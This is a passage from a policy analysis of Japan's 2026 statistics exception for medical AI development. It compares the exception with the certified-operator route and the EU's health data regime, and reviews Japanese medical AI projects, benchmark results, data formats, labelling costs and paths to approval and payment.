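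The notice requirement also keeps some deaths out of the data, because the medical data act doesn't allow the use of records from patients who died before they received a notice. Suppose a hospital treats 100 people for strokes and hands out notices at the first follow-up visit. If 20 die before that visit, the operator receives at most 80 records, all from survivors, and software trained on them would learn nothing about early deaths. Giving notice on admission would reduce the problem, but it wouldn't help with patients who died before the hospital joined the scheme.

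The act also allows researchers to use the data only for medical research and development. The council reports the complaint that this excludes policy-making, official statistics and teaching. Operators also cannot handle data on income or employment, although both affect health.

The 2026 statute amends the medical data act as well as the APPI. Watanabe notes this in a newsletter on the Diet debate but doesn't describe the changes. The act's main limits appear to have survived, since on 31 August, six weeks after promulgation, the Cabinet Office (内閣府, 2026) still described the exclusion of income data and of patients who died before notice as matters for future reform. A hospital or developer planning to use the certified route would still need to check the amended text for smaller changes.

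### The "reversal" between the two laws

The medical data act is a special law for sensitive records, and it lets only certified operators collect them. Under the exception, an uncertified company could obtain the same records through the general law. Members of the Centrist Reform Alliance in the lower house called this a "reversal", because a special law normally adds protection where the general one is too weak.

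The government replied that the APPI covers every sector and that the exception has a different, narrower purpose because it applies only to statistical processing. It rejected certification, calling it an "entrance regulation" that would defeat the aim of promoting data use.

The term comes from a wider debate about health data. An entrance regulation controls data before anyone collects or shares it, and consent is the usual example. An "exit regulation" instead applies to the intended use of the data. A Cabinet Office panel on health data has discussed moving from the first to the second. Its December 2025 summary of members' views includes the argument that Japan could stop relying on consent if it adopted several protections together: public information about uses, clear lists of permitted and forbidden purposes, strict review of each use, secure computing environments and heavier penalties.

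The exception adopts some of those safeguards: public notices, a limit on purpose and new penalties. But nobody reviews a project in advance, and the developer may work on its own computers. The government has therefore relaxed control over how data is obtained without building the main control over how it is used.

Its objection to certification also seems inconsistent with a companion bill that the Cabinet approved on the same day. Ochiai explains that this bill creates a certificate for companies that want to use state-held data, and that ministers obtain the PPC's views on privacy before granting one. The government evidently does not think certification always stifles data use. It could answer that a certified company gains the right to request state data, which makes the paperwork worthwhile, whereas the exception gives a developer no right to demand anything from a hospital.

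### Where each route is stricter

The table compares the two routes for a commercial developer.

| | Medical data act | Statistics exception | Stricter route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive identifiable records | Three certified operators | Any organisation that meets the conditions | Medical data act |
| What the developer sees | Anonymized or pseudonymized records | Records that may still identify patients, if it needs them | Medical data act |
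| Patient's say | Individual notice and a right to refuse | Public notice and no general right to refuse | Medical data act |
| Permitted purpose | Medical research and development | Any field, including marketing | Medical data act |
| Permitted results | Any research result | Only statistics and general models | Exception |
| Checks before the work starts | Certification and approval of the project | None by an outside body | Medical data act |
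| Public naming of the developer | The government's list usually gives only the type of user | Both sides must publish their names | Exception |

The government is right that the exception is narrower, but only in the results it allows. That limit matters less than it seems, because medical researchers mostly want statistics and general models. Judging by their titles, most of the 126 certified projects compare treatments, describe groups of patients or build models to predict disease. Many could probably have used the exception if it had existed.

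The last row shows an advantage of the exception for patients. The Cabinet Office's list describes most users of certified data only as "private company" or "academia", although one title names the drug maker Amgen. If Sato's record went into a certified project, she could learn from the list what the researchers were studying but usually not who they were. Under the exception, she could find the developer's name on a public web page.

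The critics are right about everything else that protects a patient. Their strongest example would be someone who has already refused. Suppose Sato tells the Matsumoto Medical Center not to supply her record to an operator. The exception's conditions do not appear to stop the hospital from later sending the same record to a software company. Her doctor's duty of confidentiality might, since it would be hard to call a disclosure appropriate after she had objected to a safer one. But that protection is uncertain, and the PPC could provide a better one by stating in its guidelines that hospitals should respect an earlier refusal.

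### Which route developers would choose

The exception could draw projects away from certified operators, depending partly on what each route offers. For the tumour detector, the exception looks more attractive because the developer needs no certificate, can approach a hospital group that already has the scans, and doesn't have to wait for individual notices. If the developer needs archived scans from patients who no longer visit, the certified route may not be able to supply them.

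The certified route is better for linking records. Operators can already link their anonymized data with the government's health databases, including the national database of insurance claims, and a law passed in December 2025 will extend this to pseudonymized data. A developer who wants to know what happened to patients years after a scan might find that worth the wait. The act also provides for supplying data to the PMDA, the agency that reviews medicines and devices, which could help a company that has to defend its evidence.

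Hospitals have reasons to prefer each route. The exception spares them from notifying every patient but leaves them to vet the company themselves. Under the medical data act, the government has already examined the operator, so a small hospital with no security staff might reasonably find it easier to hand out notices. The act was also written specifically for this kind of transfer, which probably makes the disclosure easier to justify to patients.

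Studies that follow patients over time would probably stay with the operators, while developers who need large numbers of images would go to hospitals directly. Much of the data for commercial AI would then have the weaker protection. Nobody can measure the effect before 2028, but counting new certified projects each year would be a simple way to detect it.

### The European model

Japanese officials who want a single system for health data mostly look to the European Health Data Space (EHDS), an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025. It covers the use of records to treat patients and their "secondary use" for research, policy and product development.

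For secondary use, the regulation requires hospitals and other holders of health data to supply it when a public health data access body asks for it. The duty covers 17 categories, including electronic records, insurance claims, genetic data and data from wellness apps. It starts in 2029 for most categories and in 2031 for some, such as genetic data and data from clinical trials. Individuals are exempt, as are businesses with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets. Member states may add stricter safeguards for genetic data and a few other sensitive categories.

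A developer applies to the access body for a permit and works on the data in a secure environment. Patients don't give consent, but Article 71 of the regulation lets them opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and reverse that choice later. However, a member state may pass a law that lets public bodies use the records anyway for certain important purposes.

In Europe, patients can refuse to share their data, but large hospitals generally can't. Japan's exception leaves that choice to the hospital instead of the patient. The medical data act lets both refuse, which helps to explain why it protects patients well and yields so little data.

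### The panel designing a broader system

The Cabinet Office panel has been working on a Japanese equivalent since September 2025. Its members include representatives of the drug and device industries, Keidanren, the Japan Medical Association and the national federation of cancer patients' groups. Ryuji Hamamoto, who led the work on the 2024 guidelines, and Tomohiro Kuroda, who heads LDI, are also members. Kuroda's experience is useful, but LDI, as a certified operator, has an interest in how much of any new system runs through certified operators.

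In its interim report of 23 January 2026, the panel favoured further work on the shift from consent to review of uses, with the EHDS as a reference. It also wanted a common patient identifier so that researchers could analyse different databases together. It left the hardest choices open, including how patients should be able to intervene and whether hospitals should have to supply data. Papers for its June meeting record the view that secondary use has stalled because it lacks public consensus and trust. On that view, a law should set out the country's vision and make clear that such use does not infringe patients' rights.

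In March 2026 the Cabinet Office put more specific questions to the panel, and it reprinted them for the fifteenth meeting on 31 August. It asked whether the new system should:

- cover the same broad range of data as the EHDS, including income and employment;
- allow the use of genomes and images that cannot easily be made anonymous, without processing them first, if the work takes place in a certified operator's secure environment and the patient or family has not objected;
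- include patients who died before receiving a notice, unless their families object;
- serve a wider range of purposes and users than the medical data act does.

The approach in the second question handles genomes differently from the exception. It would keep the genome in a controlled environment instead of sending it to the developer, and would give the patient a chance to refuse. This would protect the patient better without making the data less useful.

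Panel members have disagreed about how to collect the data. The panel's papers on collection include a call to make supply compulsory in principle, as in Europe. They also include warnings that doctors are too busy for extra work, so any system should record and send data automatically. European data holders can charge users for the cost of collecting and supplying data, and letting Japanese hospitals do the same might make compulsion more acceptable to them.

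The choice of identifier is just as difficult. The papers on patient identifiers record the view that an opt-out needs one. If Sato refuses, every database must be able to identify her records, even where her name is missing. But someone could use the same number to assemble her whole medical history. In May 2026, the research institute of the panel's chair, Akira Morita, proposed using My Number, Japan's national identification number, as the only identifier. One view in the panel's papers opposes using it as the key to health records, because anyone who misused a person's number might then see everything. Separate codes for each database, which a trusted body could match when necessary, would reduce that danger but make the system more complicated.

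### The June 2026 recommendations and the planned bill

The Regulatory Reform Council, which advises the government on loosening rules, wants the panel to go further and faster. In June it recommended that ministries consider requiring private holders to supply health data, possibly with an exemption for small clinics. The permitted purposes would expressly include training, testing and evaluating AI. Developers would apply to a single body for both public and private data instead of applying separately for each.

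The council combined this with stronger controls than the exception has. Researchers would normally work in a government-approved cloud environment, and supervisors would use its activity logs to detect misuse. Guidelines would require the removal of names and other details that identify a person on their own. The review body would regularly publish its decisions. Ministries would also consider whether the review body's ethical review could replace the one at the researcher's institution, which would save time but remove a second opinion.

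The council wants any ban on re-identifying patients to include an exception for serious health findings, unless the patient has said she does not want to know. Suppose a researcher testing a tumour detector finds an apparent cancer on Sato's old scan that her doctors missed. Under a strict ban, no one could tell her. Even with the exception, someone would have to decide which findings are serious enough and how to check them, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 healthy patients would frighten 1,000 people. A company using the statistics exception would also find it harder to alert patients, because it may handle the scans only for statistical purposes.

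The council called for conclusions by the summer of 2026, with the aim of submitting a bill to the ordinary Diet session of 2027. That schedule looks tight, because at the end of August the panel was still meeting and its papers still relied on the January interim report for their basic principles. The government also has to settle who pays, and whether it can compel hospitals that are already short of staff and money.

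If the bill passes, Japan could have a system with review and a right to refuse soon after the statistics exception takes effect. The council wants a law specific to medicine that does not depend on the APPI, but it doesn't specify in its recommendations whether hospitals could keep using the exception once that law exists. If they could, Sato might refuse to take part in the new system and her hospital could still lawfully send the same scan to a developer under the exception. The new law could prevent this by requiring every commercial use of hospital records to go through the review body, or by making a patient's refusal binding under both laws.

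## How much medical AI in Japan stands to gain

The Japanese Medical Science Federation told its member societies that the aim stated in the Diet debate for treating AI development as statistics was to promote it in Japan. The exception can do this only where patients' consent is a serious obstacle, which it was not for most of the prominent Japanese projects of 2025 and 2026. Their developers trained language models on textbooks and exam questions, an image model on scans from a research database, and a disease prediction model on anonymized insurance data. The exception would help most with a commercial product trained on detailed records from many hospitals, and none of these projects was of that kind.

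### Language models built without patient records

The Japanese government funded a medical language model, SIP-jmed-llm, through a research programme called SIP. The project involved 24 organisations, 17 of them medical. Kazuma Kobayashi of the National Cancer Center, one of the developers, described it at a symposium in March 2026. The second version reached the pass mark on the text-only questions of the national medical licensing exam for every year from 2018 to 2022, and on average beat GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A third version, with 13 billion parameters, roughly matched a Google model twice its size on a set of licensing questions. Newer models have since overtaken both GPT-4 and the Google model, so these results show that the Japanese models are competent but not that they lead the field.

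The developers started from an open Japanese model and trained it further on Japanese medical text. In Kobayashi's plan, developers fine-tune the model on clinical information later, when they adapt it to particular tasks. The exception might help at that stage. The medical text probably came from publications rather than hospital files, and if so, the exception makes little difference to the base model.

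Companies have also used exam questions, for which they don't need patients' permission. *Generative AI and Foundation Models in Medical Image* (2026) lists two models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, that the Japanese company Preferred Networks fine-tuned on data from the licensing exam. *MedRECT* (2025) tests whether models can correct errors in clinical text, and the Japanese half of its test comes from the 2024 and 2025 exams under an open government licence. *JMed48k* (2026) collects 48,862 official questions from the exams of 11 health professions, 9,646 of them with images.

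Language model developers who gather text from the web may gain more from the separate permission to collect sensitive information that is already public. Kobayashi listed whether to relax the rule on collecting such information as one of the open legal questions for generative AI.

A hospital can also use a language model without training one or sending records outside. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito et al., 2026) describes a system that has run inside Hokkaido University Hospital's closed network since 14 September 2026. It uses Kimi K2.6, a general model that anyone can download, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model scored 480 out of 500 on the 2026 licensing exam, but Moonshot AI released it two months after the exam, so its training data may have included the questions.

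The Hokkaido team is still connecting the system to patients' electronic records. Once the system is connected, the hospital will not need the exception, because it will process its own data on its own server and no third party will receive the data.

### Scans and insurance claims

The closest real project to the tumour detector is TotalFM, a general model for reading CT scans. Yamamoto and Kikuchi (2026) trained it on scans taken in 2024 from J-MID, a national database of medical images. The first stage used 286,667 image series from 119,275 patients at eight institutions, and the next used 141,554 series with radiologists' reports, from 57,457 patients. University researchers had therefore already assembled under the older rules a collection as large as the hypothetical one of 100,000 patients.

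TotalFM was tested on scans from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. It classified lesions more accurately than CT-CLIP, an earlier model, in five of six organs, and more accurately than Merlin, an American model, in nine of 14. It also did better than Merlin on 25 of 30 types of finding.

The ethics board of Jichi Medical University Hospital approved the work. The work's legal basis was probably the academic research exception, which would not cover a company that wanted the same scans to build a product. The new exception could help such a company substantially by letting it get the scans directly from the hospitals. The company might also need fewer scans, because the researchers have published their trained model, which others can build on.

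Insurance data was easier to obtain. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on the diagnosis and drug codes of 2.3 million patients at 32 hospitals. The data came from Medical Data Vision, a company whose database covers 519 hospitals. Because the data was anonymously processed information, the researchers needed neither consent nor an ethics review.

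Researchers trained five sizes of model, from 2.2 million to 101 million parameters, to predict who would develop high blood pressure or chronic kidney disease, or start either of two drugs, within a year. The best of the five beat a standard statistical method on every task. Larger models were better at predicting the diseases, but for the drugs the benefit of size stopped at 11 million parameters. The team used only 6% of the hospitals in the database, which suggests that access to this kind of data was not their main limit.

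Claims data leaves out a great deal. These records contained no test results or doctors' notes, and the researchers dropped any code that appeared fewer than 10,000 times to keep training stable. That left 936 diagnoses, probably not including Hanako Sato's lung disease. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) describes a model trained on fuller clinical records, which generates a patient's possible future, including laboratory values with their units and the time of each event to the minute. The model received extra training on records from 2022 alone to match recent practice, so a developer may need a steady supply of new records as well as a large archive.

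| Project | Training data | Route under the older rules | What the exception could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIP-jmed-llm | Japanese medical text | Probably no hospital records involved | Hospital notes for later, specialised versions |
| LLENS | None of its own | Hospital uses its own data internally | Nothing |
| TotalFM | CT scans from 119,275 patients, many with reports | Ethics approval, probably with the academic research exception | The same kind of data for a commercial product |
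| Claims model | Codes for 2.3 million patients | Anonymously processed information | Test results, notes and rare diagnoses |

Certified operators could supply some of the data in the last column too, though few AI developers have used these operators. Training on notes would also carry a greater risk of memorization than training on codes.

### What Japanese data adds

Kobayashi argues that Japan needs a medical model rooted in its own language, culture and institutions. Japanese surgeons treat some rectal cancers differently from Western ones, for example, and the lung cancer drug Iressa caused severe lung damage in Japanese patients. In one case where local knowledge mattered, GPT-5 and the Japanese model SIP-jmed-llm were asked how a small rural hospital could treat hereditary angioedema, a disorder that causes dangerous swelling, with a drip in its emergency room. Only SIP-jmed-llm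 suggested tranexamic acid, which small hospitals often try first because few of them stock the preferred drug. But Kobayashi also shows SIP-jmed-llm contradicting medical textbooks on a question about leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, so one good answer is weak evidence that the model is better.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models more systematically. It adapted 79 patient conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI test, to Japanese medicine, and doctors checked the 1,022 criteria for a good answer. One criterion is that the model tells a person with chest pain to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. A model's score is the share of available points it earns, after deductions for errors and unsafe advice. The models answered in October and early November 2026, and an automated grader marked their answers. The table shows a selection of the results.

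| Model | Type | Overall score | Score on Japan-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General, commercial | 0.627 | 0.679 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | General, commercial | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General, commercial | 0.490 | 0.459 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General, open | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| Weblab-MedLLM | gpt-oss-120b with Japanese medical training | 0.510 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3-32B | General, open | 0.413 | 0.301 |
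| Qwen3-Swallow-32B-SFT | Qwen3-32B with Japanese training | 0.405 | 0.365 |
| Qwen3-8B | General, open | 0.317 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-Swallow-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B with Japanese training | 0.425 | 0.385 |

The best general models scored highest even on the Japan-specific criteria, such as those on domestic drugs and guidelines. The leading commercial models also made fewer serious mistakes, incurring 34 to 42 severe penalties each, compared with 74 to 95 for the smaller open and Japanese models. The difference partly reflects size, since the Japanese models are much smaller.

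Comparing each model with the one it came from removes most of that problem. Japanese training greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter model but made no clear difference to the 32-billion-parameter model's overall score. Weblab-MedLLM, trained on synthetic text made from Japanese medical papers, textbooks, guidelines and exams, improved only slightly on gpt-oss-120b. Reasoning also helped a small model. The version of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model with 8 billion parameters, that reasoned before answering scored 0.428, compared with 0.296 for the version that answered directly.

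These results for Japanese text don't measure what hospital records would add. The closest evidence is the Yale experiment by Li and colleagues, in which training on inpatient notes made a small model's diagnoses somewhat more accurate. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a frontier model and Japanese notes. That comparison would be worth running before hospitals hand over millions of notes, because the gain may shrink in larger models, as it did with Japanese text.

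Some local knowledge doesn't need to be in the training data. Enda and colleagues wrote 180 questions about hospital manuals, treatment guidelines and the national fee schedule. Kimi K2.6 answered 10.7% correctly from memory, 81.3% when given the results of a single search, and 97.2% when it could search and read the documents itself. The development team wrote the questions, so staff might ask harder ones, but the size of the improvement leaves little doubt that looking things up works. A hospital can give a model these documents without affecting any patient's privacy.

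The case for local data is stronger for images. A model that learns the quirks of one hospital's scanners and patients may do worse elsewhere. In a 2018 experiment, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American institutions. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Moving a model to another country could cause a similar drop, since scanners, patients and the reasons for ordering a scan may all differ.

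TotalFM outperformed the two earlier models, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. TotalFM examines organs one at a time, uses a Japanese text model and learned from many more scans than CT-CLIP, so its advantage may have little to do with nationality. Yamamoto and Kikuchi also kept the part of TotalFM that reads images fixed, attached a language model, and trained the combination on Merlin's dataset to write reports. Much of what TotalFM learned from Japanese scans evidently carried over to American ones, because the combination performed about as well as existing models. Learning from foreign scans may be similarly useful in Japan.

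The variety of scans could matter more for the tumour detector than their number. Scans from fifty hospitals with different machines would probably help it more than the same number from one hospital group. The exception makes such pooling easier. A developer could check whether pooling improves the detector by training it on 10,000 scans and then on 100,000, and testing both versions at hospitals that supplied neither set.

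### Electronic records, formats and labels

Removing the need for consent doesn't make paper records usable for training AI. In the health ministry's 2023 survey, about two-thirds of general hospitals and 55% of clinics had electronic records, compared with over 90% of hospitals with at least 400 beds. According to Ochiai, a reform passed in December 2025 aims to bring adoption to about 100% by the end of 2030. Even if it succeeds, many small hospitals will have only a few years of digital records in the early 2030s. Models trained before then will mostly reflect patients at large hospitals, who tend to be sicker.

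Electronic records are not necessarily compatible. The government plans to launch a national service for sharing them between hospitals in the winter of 2026–27, using HL7 FHIR, an international standard for exchanging health data. According to the Regulatory Reform Council, the service will carry referral letters, discharge summaries, check-up reports, and basic items such as diagnoses, allergies and certain test results. It will not at first carry full radiology and pathology reports or the text of doctors' notes. It will also delete most records within five years, which will make it hard to follow a child with cancer into adulthood.

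The council recommended considering longer storage and a wider range of data. Ryuta Hamamoto (2026) reports in *Regulatory Reform 2026 and Healthcare, Nursing Care and Medicine* that on 21 July 2026 the Cabinet adopted a regulatory reform plan that covers the use of electronic records. A database for researchers that draws on the sharing service should open in the 2028 fiscal year, around the time the exception takes effect. Developers of software that predicts disease from diagnoses and test results could find a standardised national database more useful than permission to negotiate with each hospital.

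The council also reports that users most want the text doctors type into records, which needs processing before anyone can analyse it. The exception lets a hospital send this text but doesn't remove the need for processing. The Cabinet Office describes Japan's health data as excellent in quality and quantity, thanks to universal insurance. That description is more plausible for insurance claims, which every hospital codes in much the same way, than for clinical notes.

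Labelling is another cost. Hisada and colleagues paid doctors about 860,000 yen for roughly 80 hours of work on their test, or nearly 11,000 yen an hour. At that rate, labelling 100,000 scans would cost about 90 million yen if a radiologist took five minutes to outline the suspicious areas on each. A second opinion would double the cost but may be necessary, because two doctors who judged the same answers for the test agreed only 76% of the time.

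Developers can avoid much of this expense. Yamamoto and Kikuchi used software to match sentences in the radiologists' reports to organs in the scans, which gave them about 224,000 labelled examples without new work by doctors. But radiologists mostly write about what is wrong, so the researchers treated any organ that a report didn't mention as normal. If the radiologist had missed a tumour, the software would label it as healthy tissue. Linking scans to later biopsies would catch some of these errors, but the PPC has yet to settle whether the exception allows such links.

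Hospitals' willingness to share may limit developers more than any of these problems. Hospitals can still refuse to share data under the exception, and most keep their record systems on closed internal networks. Hokkaido University Hospital does not let patient data leave its network for processing, so staff cannot use outside AI services on that data. A hospital with such a policy would have to change it before sending scans to a company, even if the APPI allows the transfer.

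### Approval and payment

A company with a finished tumour detector still has to get it approved as a medical device. The exception can help it gather scans for testing, but the regulator decides how much evidence is enough. Japan has two separate schemes that make approval easier for software, though Ochiai treats them as one. Two-step approval lets a company start selling software with limited claims and prove its clinical benefit later. IDATEN lets a company agree on planned improvements with the regulator in advance, so it can update the product faster.

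IDATEN and the exception could work well together. A company that wants to improve its detector every year needs permission to update it, which IDATEN can provide, and new scans, which the exception offers a lawful way to get. Without the exception, the company might not have the data for an update.

Payment is a bigger obstacle for many products. Most care in Japan goes through public health insurance, and Ochiai notes that the use of medical AI depends heavily on whether the insurance fee schedule covers it. If a hospital earns nothing extra for using the detector, it must pay for the software itself, and many university hospitals are already losing money. The 2026 revision of the schedule made the use of AI a priority. It also tied a payment for clerical support to compliance with the government's AI guidelines, which favours software that writes documents over software that reads scans.

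Changing what the software is allowed to do could matter as much as a fee. Japanese law reserves diagnosis for doctors, and in municipal cancer screening two doctors read each image. Officials are discussing whether AI could take over part of that work. If the detector replaced one of the two readings, it could save a doctor's time on every scan, which would give screening programmes a clear reason to buy it. The APPI amendment has no bearing on that decision.

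### Who is likely to benefit

Drug companies may benefit soonest. They can use the exception to study how patients respond to treatment, plan trials or estimate the market for a drug, and this analysis needs neither device approval nor a place in the fee schedule. Many already buy anonymized data, so they would gain the detail that anonymization removes. The exception does not speed up the trials themselves. Only about 1.3% of multi-hospital trials in Japan use a single ethics review, according to a 2025 survey that Ochiai cites, and separate rules set a target of 80% within eight years of taking effect.

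Large hospitals have the data that developers want and the staff to prepare it. They gain a way to work with companies to turn research into products. Small hospitals have less data to offer and may find it too expensive to vet a developer. If developers then train mostly on large hospitals' records, the software may work less well in small hospitals, where a shortage of specialists makes it most useful.

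Start-ups that make image-reading software have the most to gain in principle, because they often have no patients of their own and can't afford to seek consent from other people's patients. But they would have to persuade hospitals to trust them, then stay in business until their products were approved and paid for. An established maker of scanners or record systems already has contracts with hundreds of hospitals and could probably reach agreements faster. The exception may therefore strengthen companies that hospitals already know.

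Foreign AI companies need the exception less for language models than for imaging software. Their general models already lead on Japanese medical questions, and Kobayashi reports that Japanese hospitals are connecting commercial models to their record systems, mainly to draft discharge summaries. These companies can sell more in Japan without training on Japanese records. For imaging software, the exception lets a foreign company that meets the PPC's conditions adapt its product to Japanese scanners and patients. Japanese developers would get the same access to data, so the law gives them no particular advantage in Japan.

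By early December 2026, no company or hospital appeared to have announced that it would use the exception, though private plans would be easy to miss. The PPC's rules were still in draft, so companies had good reason to wait. Once the exception takes effect in 2028, the notices that both sides must publish will provide the first reliable evidence of demand.
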